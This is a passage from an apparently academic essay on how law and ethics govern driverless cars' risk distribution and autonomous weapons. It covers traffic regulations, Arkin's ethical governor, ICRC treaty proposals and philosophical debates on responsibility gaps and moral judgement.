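The ban also applies only when the car cannot avoid endangering somebody's life. It does not clearly cover a planner that routinely passes old people slightly closer than other people when the car could have slowed down. For ordinary traffic, the regulation requires the authority that approves a car's operating area to find that the car will not endanger people significantly more than normal local traffic does. This requirement limits the total danger but not how it is distributed among people.

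### European recommendations and other countries' standards

In 2020 an expert group that Bonnefon chaired for the European Commission made twenty recommendations. One is that no category of road user should face more danger from driverless cars than from conventional driving. Another is that cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. The group did not prescribe what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. It would accept the car's behaviour if that behaviour "emerges organically" from a way of distributing risk that makes roads safer and treats categories of road users more equally.

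The recommendations have no legal force, but they address how risk is distributed more directly than most laws do. A fleet that reduced total injuries by putting cyclists in more danger would fail the test, which applies to each category of road user separately. The test would still allow a fleet to give passengers nearly all of the safety improvement, and only the recommendation about equal protection would count against that.

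Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The government asked for evidence on the principles in summer 2025 and planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, so in 2026 it was still building the system to apply the standard. The standard indirectly protects cyclists, because a careful driver gives them room. But it doesn't settle what a car should do in Millar's tunnel, where two careful and competent drivers might well make opposite choices.

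The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, which Hölzer cites in defence of braking by default, covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over. These cars must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When another vehicle cuts in, a collision counts as preventable if a model driver could have avoided it. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. A car that does no worse than this driver could still hit someone without breaking the rule. By early 2026, negotiators had also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems that would require manufacturers to present a safety case, a documented argument that their system poses no unreasonable risk.

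In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and seat belts, not how well software drives. In its 2016 guidance, the federal government asked companies to explain how their cars handled ethical considerations, but it dropped the request from the 2017 version. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, reports that in July 2026 the federal road safety agency warned of a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. Later that month, the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky wants these standards to specify what a car should do when, for instance, a police officer waves it through a red light. This would help with harm that crash figures don't capture, such as the danger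 to a patient waiting for an ambulance that a driverless car has blocked.

| Rules | How safe overall | Who is exposed to danger |
|---|---|---|
| German law | Not significantly more dangerous than normal local traffic | No weighting by personal characteristics, and no priority for occupants. Numbers left open |
| European recommendations, 2020 | Less harm than conventional driving | No category of road user worse off, and more equal protection |
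| British Act, 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Not settled |
| United Nations lane-keeping regulation | No foreseeable and preventable collisions | A swerve must not cause another collision. Otherwise not settled |
| United States federal rules | Performance standards in development | Not settled. State traffic law and the courts decide |

### A duty of care to every road user

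American law may already contain the missing rule. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, whose group includes the engineer Christian Gerdes, argue that traffic codes, court decisions and legal defences together form a social contract for driving. A car that meets the duty of care this contract imposes has done everything that ethics requires. They translate the contract into three rules, in order of priority:

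1. The car keeps its duty of care to each road user, and never breaches its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It may break a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying would do more harm, and nobody else is put at risk.
3. Otherwise it obeys the traffic code, including speed limits that human drivers routinely exceed. Where the code uses words such as "reasonable", the car may do what keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is not unreasonable.

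The permission to break traffic rules comes from the defence of necessity. In Florida, for example, this defence requires that the defendant faced a real and imminent danger, had no reasonable alternative, and avoided more harm than they caused. A Texas court has held that drivers commit no offence by leaving their lane when this is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes says that a car that crosses a double yellow line on an empty road to avoid a bicycle may have violated the traffic code but has not broken the law.

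The German commission warned against turning such defences into software. A court that excuses a driver for killing one person to save others does so afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, and a programmer cannot claim the same excuse in advance. This warning barely applies to the double yellow line example, because crossing the line harms nobody.

The planner implements the duty of care as a minimum distance around the car, which varies with speed and road conditions. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a two-lane road and the car cannot stop in time. The car crosses into the other lane if it is empty. Otherwise, it stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will still hit the pedestrian. In the three-manoeuvre emergency, the car would also brake instead of swerving towards the cyclist, although the swerve has a lower total risk. It would not steer into the barrier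 either, because D'Amato and colleagues do not let a car create one collision to resolve another.

Most dilemmas do not arise under these rules because the car never has to compare victims. It has to predict distances, which planners already do, but not how badly each person would be hurt. The result is nearly the same as Lawlor's rule against swerves that put other people at risk.

The drawback of this simplicity is that any collision counts as harm, however slight. As written, the principles would forbid a car from scraping an empty parked car to avoid hitting a child. German law requires the car to scrape the parked car in that case, and Florida's necessity defence would probably excuse a human driver who did so. The principles are therefore stricter than the law from which D'Amato and colleagues derive them. The principles could include an exception for damage to property. But if a child's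 life matters more than a scraped door, it also matters more than a bruise to the driver of an occupied car, and a planner that takes this into account is again comparing harms to different people.

The principles also don't help when two people are already in the car's path and it can miss only one of them. The car must mitigate the imminent collision, but its duty to one person gives it no reason to hit the other. The German commission could not agree on this kind of case either.

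Someone must also decide how much distance due care requires. Suppose the oncoming car in the pedestrian example is 80 metres away. The driverless car may cross the line to save the pedestrian only if the required minimum distance is small enough; otherwise, crossing would breach its duty to the oncoming driver, and it must stay in its lane. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overly cautious distance removes useful escape routes, and they consider the distance in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' model larger than the law requires. But courts have ruled on few such questions, their rulings apply only in their own state, and a jury may not decide what was reasonable until after someone has been hurt.

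German law is more cautious about who may interpret the rules. If a driverless car could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law, section 1e requires it to put itself in a safe state and suggest a manoeuvre for a remote human supervisor to approve or reject. The car must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. D'Amato and colleagues would let the software decide that a double-parked van is an obstruction and drive around it where the traffic code allows exceptions for obstructions. The German procedure keeps a person responsible for any decision to break the law, but it could cause long delays if many cars sent requests at once, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

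### Owner, maker or state

Where the law leaves open whose life a car should put first, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 that the passenger should decide. Their "ethical knob" would run from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the passengers. The manufacturer would only have to make the car carry out the passenger's choice. Part of their reasoning is legal. A driver who saves their own life by harming a stranger can sometimes plead necessity, but a programmer cannot, because the programmer was never in danger.

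The German commission had a similar worry about programmers. It imagined a car on a hillside road that must either endanger children playing ahead or drive over a cliff. A programmer might choose correctly for the person inside, but someone else would still be deciding about that person's death, and a state that prescribed the answer would be acting paternalistically. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* includes an interview with Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

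Personal settings would lead to the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller describe. Suppose two owners, Carla and David, each face an emergency in which their car can expose either its owner to 1 unit of risk or the other owner to 3. The table shows each person's total risk, using invented figures, and lower is better.

| | David's car minimises harm | David's car protects David |
|---|---|---|
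| Carla's car minimises harm | Carla 1, David 1 | Carla 4, David 0 |
| Carla's car protects Carla | Carla 0, David 4 | Carla 3, David 3 |

Carla is 1 unit safer if her car protects her, whatever David chooses, and the same is true for David. So both choose protection and face 3 units each, whereas a law requiring every car to minimise harm would have left them with 1 each.

This appeal to self-interest works only if people can endanger one another. If David rides a bicycle, he has no setting to change. Carla then faces 1 unit and David none if her car minimises harm, but she faces none and David 3 units if it protects her. The law therefore only makes Carla worse off. There is still a good case for imposing it on her, but that case rests on fairness to David, not on her self-interest. This is a serious gap, because pedestrians and cyclists most need protection from other people's settings.

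The table also supports laws other than the one Gogoll and Müller want. If Carla and David each ended up with 2 units when cars always braked in lane, both would prefer a law requiring this to a free choice of settings. They would like a harm-minimising law even better, but only because their positions are the same. Any mandatory rule may also put people off driverless cars, as surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggested.

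One compromise is a knob that lets passengers accept more danger than the law requires but not shift danger onto others. This respects the commission's concern about autonomy, because choosing to risk your own life is very different from choosing to risk a stranger's. But a parent who turned the knob would also be choosing for any children in the car. The knob might also achieve little, judging by the poor results of the altruistic setting in *Considering Perspectives*.

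A passenger who takes a ten-minute taxi ride is unlikely to study the car's ethical settings. The company that runs the fleet will probably choose them, and it has a commercial reason to please paying customers. Kirchmair argues that neither companies nor private individuals may make such life-or-death decisions, except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks, so on this view the state must decide how cars behave in moral dilemmas.

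That is a convincing argument about who should decide, but a duty to regulate does not determine what the regulation should contain. States have to set some limit on drink-driving, for example, but the Convention does not specify it. The argument also counts against Germany's own law, which leaves open whether cars may save the greater number, so manufacturers have to program an answer. Kirchmair therefore thinks the Act falls short as a model for other countries.

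## The rules of war and attempts to program them

Soldiers are expected to kill people on purpose, so the law of war specifies whom they may attack and how much harm to bystanders they may cause. Traffic law contains little about whom a car may hit, because drivers are not supposed to hit anyone. The most detailed rules of war are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its central rules as customary law that binds every country. If a weapon's software could apply these rules, its designers would not have to choose between moral theories or consult the public.

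### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 48 of the treaty requires armies to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warship meets the first condition by its nature, but a school meets it only through use, for example while soldiers are firing from its windows.

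People's status can change even faster. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants gain protection when they clearly express an intention to surrender, or when wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. If it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are.

Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target may also harm civilians. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no ratio. The words "expected" and "anticipated" make the test depend on the commander's forecast rather than the attack's outcome.

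Article 57 also requires precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An attack can therefore be proportionate but still unlawful, for example, if a smaller bomb would have worked as well with less harm to civilians.

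| Duty | What software would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Distinction | What an object is and how the enemy is using it now, and whether a person is fighting, surrendering or wounded |
| Proportionality | How many civilians the blast would reach, including those indoors, and how much the attack would help at that moment |
| Precautions | Whether another weapon, time or target would do less harm, and what has changed since launch |

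Sensors can supply only part of the information needed to apply the rules of war. A camera may show a truck near a bridge, but it cannot show whether the army still needs the bridge destroyed.

### Arkin's case for robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in the 2000s that robots could eventually obey these rules better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq, in which about 10% admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

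A robot has no anger or fear. It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is clear, even at the risk of being destroyed. Arkin added that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they took it for a fighter diving at them, although the ship's instruments showed it climbing. Arkin thought software could avoid such errors, combine data from more sensors than a person can follow, and report abuses by the soldiers around it.

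The point about self-protection is good, but it supports remote control as much as autonomy, since an operator hundreds of miles away is not in danger either. The point about expectations is weaker, because software also makes classification errors. In 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen.

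### The ethical governor

In 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype they called an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor does not look for targets. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack, and the governor passes the command to the weapon, changes it or blocks it, as follows:

1. The governor receives the proposed attack, sensor data, the boundaries of the mission and any outside intelligence. Each possible target comes with a label, such as "combatant", and a figure for how certain the label is. If this figure is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it may move to get a better view.
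2. The governor turns the data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Those from the laws of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement, which are the orders on the use of force for a particular mission. A single violated prohibition blocks the attack.
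4. It looks for an obligation that applies, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If it finds none, the robot holds fire, even though nothing forbids the attack.
5. It estimates collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries different release positions, rejects any that violate a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate of casualties and damage. If the estimate is still too high for the target's importance, it tries the next weapon.
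6. It either permits the attack with the chosen weapon and position, or blocks it and reports which constraint was responsible.

A small table in the software defines "too high". Each target has a level of military necessity from 1 to 5. Level 1 permits no collateral damage, level 2 permits low damage, levels 3 and 4 permit medium damage, and level 5 permits high damage. The researchers made up these limits for the demonstration, along with the figures for the weapons:

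| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius of danger to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

They tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected positions from which a bomb would damage either building, then permitted one from which it would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi.

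The taxi case shows a flaw in the procedure. The governor stops once it finds an acceptable position for the bomb, so it never evaluates the missiles. The drone carried four Hellfires, and if each had an independent 20% chance of success, firing all four would have about a 59% chance of destroying the convoy. With a danger radius of only 20 feet, they might well have spared the taxi. A commander could reasonably prefer the bomb's 90% chance, but Article 57 requires attackers to consider the alternative. A programmer could fix this by having the governor compare all the weapons, though the comparison would still need a rule for how much chance of success to give up for each life spared.

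A more serious limitation was that the prototype relied on the simulation for its labels. Arkin and colleagues described accurate target recognition as a major assumption of their research. The governor could therefore show that a program can apply stated prohibitions to correct descriptions, but not that a weapon could produce such descriptions in a war.

### What happened to the governor

Arkin's group built other prototypes. One, described in Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2016), *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, advises an operator about responsibility before a mission. The paper also considers what happens when operators override the system. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) argue in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that other robots, such as those that care for old people, also need ways to enforce moral standards. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that he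 had submitted the governor project, got little or no feedback, and did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use it.

No military has announced a weapon that assesses proportionality without a person. Armies use software to estimate blast damage, but people decide whether that damage is acceptable. The autonomous weapons in service avoid most of the problem by attacking a narrow range of targets. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, they typically attack missiles, radars or warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The paper warns that militaries are loosening these limits. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones able to strike independently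 have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely.

### Why the judgements resist programming

Proportionality requires weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, but the two have no common unit, and the treaty does not say how to convert one into the other. The governor's table can compare them only because somebody has already decided that a level 3 target justifies "medium" damage. At level 5 the table permits even high damage, so the governor would never block an attack for causing excessive harm to civilians, although Article 51 applies to every target, however valuable.

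A car's cost function also weighs unlike things against each other, such as injury and delay, but engineers can set those weights publicly and keep them for years. Military advantage can change within an hour. Destroying a bridge may save a battalion while enemy tanks are approaching it, but achieve nothing once they have crossed. Assigning a target a level of necessity therefore requires judging the state of the battle, which the weapon may have no way to observe.

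Distinction is also hard to program, because a person's appearance may not show whether it is lawful to attack them. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a shepherd guarding his flock. Someone who lays a mine and walks home may have regained civilian protection on the way. Wounded soldiers may be unable to raise their hands to surrender. The ICRC concludes that using pre-programmed target profiles against people is difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with the law, because people in a war can move and behave in endless ways.

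Better recognition would help, but how much depends on the share of civilians among the people near the weapon. Suppose software correctly labels 95% of fighters and wrongly labels 5% of civilians as fighters. In a trench with 95 fighters and 5 civilians, fewer than 1 in 300 of the people it labels as fighters will be civilians. In a town with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, it will label 19 fighters and 49 civilians as fighters, so 72% of those labelled will be civilians. A program that distinguishes fairly well between fighters and civilians in the trench could therefore be disastrous in the town. A certainty threshold that ignores this difference in the share of civilians would not implement the treaty's presumption in favour of civilians.

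The ICRC also objects to weapons whose users cannot understand, predict or explain what they do, and compares using them to "blind firing". This objection seems too strong for all opaque software. The treaty requires that a weapon can be aimed at a specific military objective and its effects limited, and an opaque system with a low, well-measured error rate might meet those requirements. But an error rate measured on a test range may not hold in battle, where the enemy is trying to deceive the sensors. The objection is much more convincing against software that keeps learning after launch, because the software has changed since people tested it.

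### Comparing weapons with soldiers, or confining them

Some reply that soldiers find these judgements hard too. Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, and that software may one day do it as well as people or better. The ICRC answers that the duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must be people, and that people remain accountable for their decisions. The wording supports the ICRC's reading, although a commander can rely on instruments to form a judgement.

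Comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers is fair in principle, since it would be odd to reject a weapon for mistakes that soldiers make twice as often. But nobody has data on weapons comparable to Waymo's safety record for cars. Researchers can compare crashes per mile for driverless cars and human drivers on the same streets, while battles differ too much for such a comparison, and armies keep much of the data secret. The result would also depend on which humans the weapon is compared with, since a frightened conscript at a checkpoint performs very differently from a drone crew with a lawyer beside them. And a weapon that halved civilian deaths overall could still make individual strikes that the treaty forbids, and the lower total would not excuse them.

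A governor could also restrain people instead of replacing them. It could block a soldier's shot at a hospital but never start an attack itself. This would keep much of the benefit that Arkin hoped for, and labeling errors would usually prevent a legitimate attack rather than kill a civilian.

The other reply to the objections about context is to use autonomous weapons only in places and against targets for which a commander can make the necessary judgements beforehand. A gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a warship on the open sea, for example, hardly needs to recognise surrender. This is the most practical reply, and it is close to how armed forces have used most of these weapons. It is harder to apply where civilians may come and go.

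### A radar site beside a market

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an air-defence radar before a bombing raid passes at 9:00. The available weapon, which resembles the Harpy, will circle from 6:00 to 10:00 and dive when the enemy switches the radar on. Any civilian within 50 metres of the impact has a 40% chance of being killed. Farm workers arrive at 7:00, and there is a busy market beside the site from 8:00 to 9:00. All the figures are invented.

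| Time of strike | Civilians within 50 metres | Expected civilian deaths | Value of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00–7:00 | 0 | 0 | Protects the raid |
| 7:00–8:00 | 5 | 2 | Protects the raid |
| 8:00–9:00 | 30 | 12 | Protects the raid |
| 9:00–10:00 | 5 | 2 | Little, as the aircraft have passed |

The commander judges that up to five expected deaths would not be excessive while the raid depends on the strike, but that even one would be excessive afterwards. If the radar is equally likely to come on in any of the four hours, the average is four deaths. The operation might then seem lawful if all four hours counted as one attack.

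Lawyers disagree about what counts as an attack. The ICRC treats each strike on a target the weapon selects as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it and whenever it happens, and so must rule out any strike after 8:00. That seems right, because averaging across the possible strikes would let an empty field at dawn offset a crowded market at 8:30.

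The commander can settle much of this before launch by specifying the radar's signal, the search area and the size of the warhead, and by setting the weapon to destroy itself harmlessly at 8:00. But a radar that stays silent until then survives to threaten the raid.

Other facts are beyond the commander's control. A column of refugees may stop beside the radar at 7:15, or the enemy may move the radar into a hospital courtyard. Designers could add a camera that aborts the dive if it counts more than 12 people nearby, because 13 would bring the expected deaths above five. That would protect refugees the camera could see, but not people indoors. The limit of 12 would also become too high if the air force called off the raid at 7:30, since even the deaths of two farm workers would then be excessive. The weapon's sensors cannot detect that the raid has been cancelled, so someone has to send it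 new orders over a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam.

The duty to cancel an attack when a problem "becomes apparent" achieves little if the link fails, because nobody who could act will learn of the problem. An ordinary missile that nobody can recall raises the same difficulty, but usually only for minutes. With the circling weapon, the difficulty lasts for hours, so commanders have good reason to keep the active period short and to withdraw the weapon if they lose contact.

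### Official positions in late 2026

The ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons, which a separate advocacy paper calls "the most unacceptable ones" (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC's position paper proposes banning weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, allow them only where no civilians are present, and require effective human supervision with the means to intervene and switch them off. Under these limits, the commander could use the weapon against the radar only between 6:00 and 7:00, before the farm workers arrive, although the proportionality judgement would have allowed another hour.

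The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a treaty clause that would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned them, and the ICRC regards mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Another clause would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. These stay military, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be taking children home by the time a weapon strikes it.

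These clauses would remove many of the hardest judgements, but not all. A tank's crew may be trying to surrender, and a weapon that recognises only the tank's shape cannot detect this. The limits on place and time and the requirement for supervision are therefore still necessary.

American policy, set out in Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023), leaves much more to the military. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not ban weapons that target people. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships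 or bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The word "appropriate" lets the required level of judgment vary with the weapon and the setting. That is sensible for a gun on a warship, but for the radar strike, the directive sets no minimum level that an outsider could check.

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. By July 2026, a group of government experts had a draft that would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and that called for human judgement and control. The International Committee of the Red Cross considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations but objected that it did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to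 objects that are military by nature.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed starting treaty negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, but left open whether it will be legally binding, as *The Science Diplomat* reported that month. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Until governments adopt new rules, autonomous weapons remain subject to the existing rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Each army decides how much of the required judgement its commanders must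 complete before they activate a weapon.

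## The case against letting machines decide

Some philosophers would object to an army using an autonomous weapon even if it applied the rules of war as well as the best military lawyers do. They object to a machine making the decision to kill, however good its rules are.

### Someone to hold responsible

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an unmanned aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for a threat. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that killing these ones would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is hard to say who should face trial here. The argument runs as follows:

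1. An army may use a weapon only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it typically causes.
2. We cannot justly blame the programmers if they warned of the risk and the weapon learns to act in ways they could not predict.
3. We cannot justly blame the commander if the orders do not determine whom the weapon attacks.
4. We cannot blame the machine, because it cannot suffer, and so nothing we do to it would be punishment.
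5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. So armies may not use such weapons.

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. Sparrow accepts that wars involve accidents that are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that would routinely leave such a gap. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. On the fourth premise, he adds that if a machine could suffer in a way that moved us to pity, its destruction would matter much as a soldier's death does, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would not reduce the loss.

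Sparrow's argument is narrower than its title suggests, applying only to future machines that learn from experience and form something like their own goals. He treats existing autonomous weapons like artillery, whose commander is responsible for shells that land off target. The future machines would resemble child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control fully but don't understand enough to take the blame.

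Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. He concludes in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, 2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us". *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly holds that machines get their goals from people, so they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. The charge of incoherence seems hasty, since a ten-year-old makes genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them.

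But child soldiers are an awkward example for Sparrow too. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that when the Lord's Resistance Army armed abducted children in and around Uganda, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings. Giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent, much like letting a learner drive alone. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also argues that people in the military chain of command should answer for what a machine does.

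This closes the gap when an army has been careless, but not when the designers tested the weapon thoroughly, the commander kept within its limits, and it still bombed people who were surrendering. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for such deaths, but deny that this rules the weapon out. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, nobody is at fault, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere. Similarly, a company may sell a malaria drug that makes one patient in 1,000 hallucinate without doing anything wrong, even though it owes those patients compensation.

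They set two conditions for weapons. Enemy civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. To show that a lower death toll alone would not be enough, they compare policies, some from the philosopher James Lenman, for 20 million people.

| Policy | Risk of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
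| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Endanger some to protect the rest | 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people, 1 in 19 million for the other 19 million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Endangering some people to protect the rest causes fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk, but it exposes a million people to five times the danger for the benefit of others. Completely protecting half the people is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than doing nothing would. Weapons that met both conditions would resemble this second case, because the army's own soldiers would leave the battlefield and enemy civilians would be safer than before.

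The comparison assumes that the war would happen anyway. If a government starts a war because it no longer has to risk its soldiers, civilians who would otherwise have been at peace are less safe because of the weapons. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that any large military advantage can have this effect. That is a fair answer to someone who singles out autonomous weapons, but the weapons would still have put those civilians in danger.

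### When redress would cost lives

An army can meet part of Sparrow's demand without finding a culprit. The philosopher Linda Eggert points out that people can owe compensation without being to blame, for instance because they caused the harm or benefited from it. Victims can still have a claim when the wrongdoer is dead. Punishment, however, requires blame.

People could also accept responsibility beforehand. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that someone of high enough rank sign a "blank check", agreeing to answer for whatever the machine does. Victims' relatives would then know who had accepted responsibility, and the signatory would have a strong reason to be careful. But a general who signed would not be guilty of a massacre that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. The general could explain why the army sent the machine, but perhaps not why it killed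 those particular men.

A more surprising proposal is to punish the machine. The philosopher Zac Cogley argues in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that designers could build in "machine guilt", an internal state, not necessarily painful, that registers a wrong and makes the machine revise how it evaluates similar acts. If we punish people to educate or deter them, or to express condemnation, destroying or disabling a guilty machine might serve the same purposes. Cogley concedes that designers could instead make the machine correct itself as soon as someone told it it had done wrong. Punishing it would then be hard to distinguish from repairing it, and a victim's family could reasonably want more than a repair.

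Eggert thinks the deeper difficulty is a conflict between reducing harm and being able to redress it. In a hypothetical campaign, human troops would unlawfully kill 100 civilians and courts could convict the killers, while machines would unlawfully kill 60 and courts would have nobody to convict. If we insist that someone can be convicted, we must send the troops, and 40 more civilians will die.

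Eggert does not claim to resolve the conflict in general, but says it would seem "fetishistic" to prefer more harm so that there is someone to hold accountable. Redress matters because people's rights matter, and preventing violations of those rights should come first. This argument is convincing, and it makes Sparrow's first premise a reason to be weighed against others rather than a condition that must be met. If machines and troops would kill equally many civilians, the chance of holding someone to account could still be enough reason to use troops.

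Sparrow has a further reply, because he also values accountability for its effects on how people fight. Commanders who know that nobody will be blamed may use the machines more freely, and the 60 deaths may rise to 110. How likely this is depends on the law, since a state could prosecute commanders for careless deployment even if it could not fairly prosecute them for every death.

### Judgement and the right reasons

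Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections that do not depend on finding a culprit. The first is about whether anyone can codify moral judgement, or reduce it to rules:

1. Deciding whom to kill in war takes moral judgement.
2. No set of rules can capture moral judgement.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. So a machine cannot exercise the judgement that these decisions require.

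Philosophers with very different theories support the second premise. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that rules of conduct always need exceptions. W. D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties, thought that someone with conflicting duties can only study the situation and form an opinion about which duty matters more. Arkin's ethical governor, which could not recognise an excessive attack on a top-level target, is a small example of the problem.

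The third premise is much weaker. Cogley calls it outdated because a program can learn to play chess well, and to take account of things like the king's safety, without anyone writing rules for doing so. Goodall has suggested training a network on people's scores of recorded and simulated crashes, and Cogley thinks developers could do the same with recordings of battles. As a program, a trained network still follows rules, but only in a sense that covers any process mathematics can describe, possibly including what happens in a brain. Mill and Ross were writing about rules that a person could state and apply. The remaining doubt is whether a trained system will judge well in situations unlike its examples, which testing can partly settle.

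The second objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So a machine that decides whom to kill violates this requirement, even if it kills only people whom a good soldier would kill.
4. So there is always a moral reason against letting it decide.

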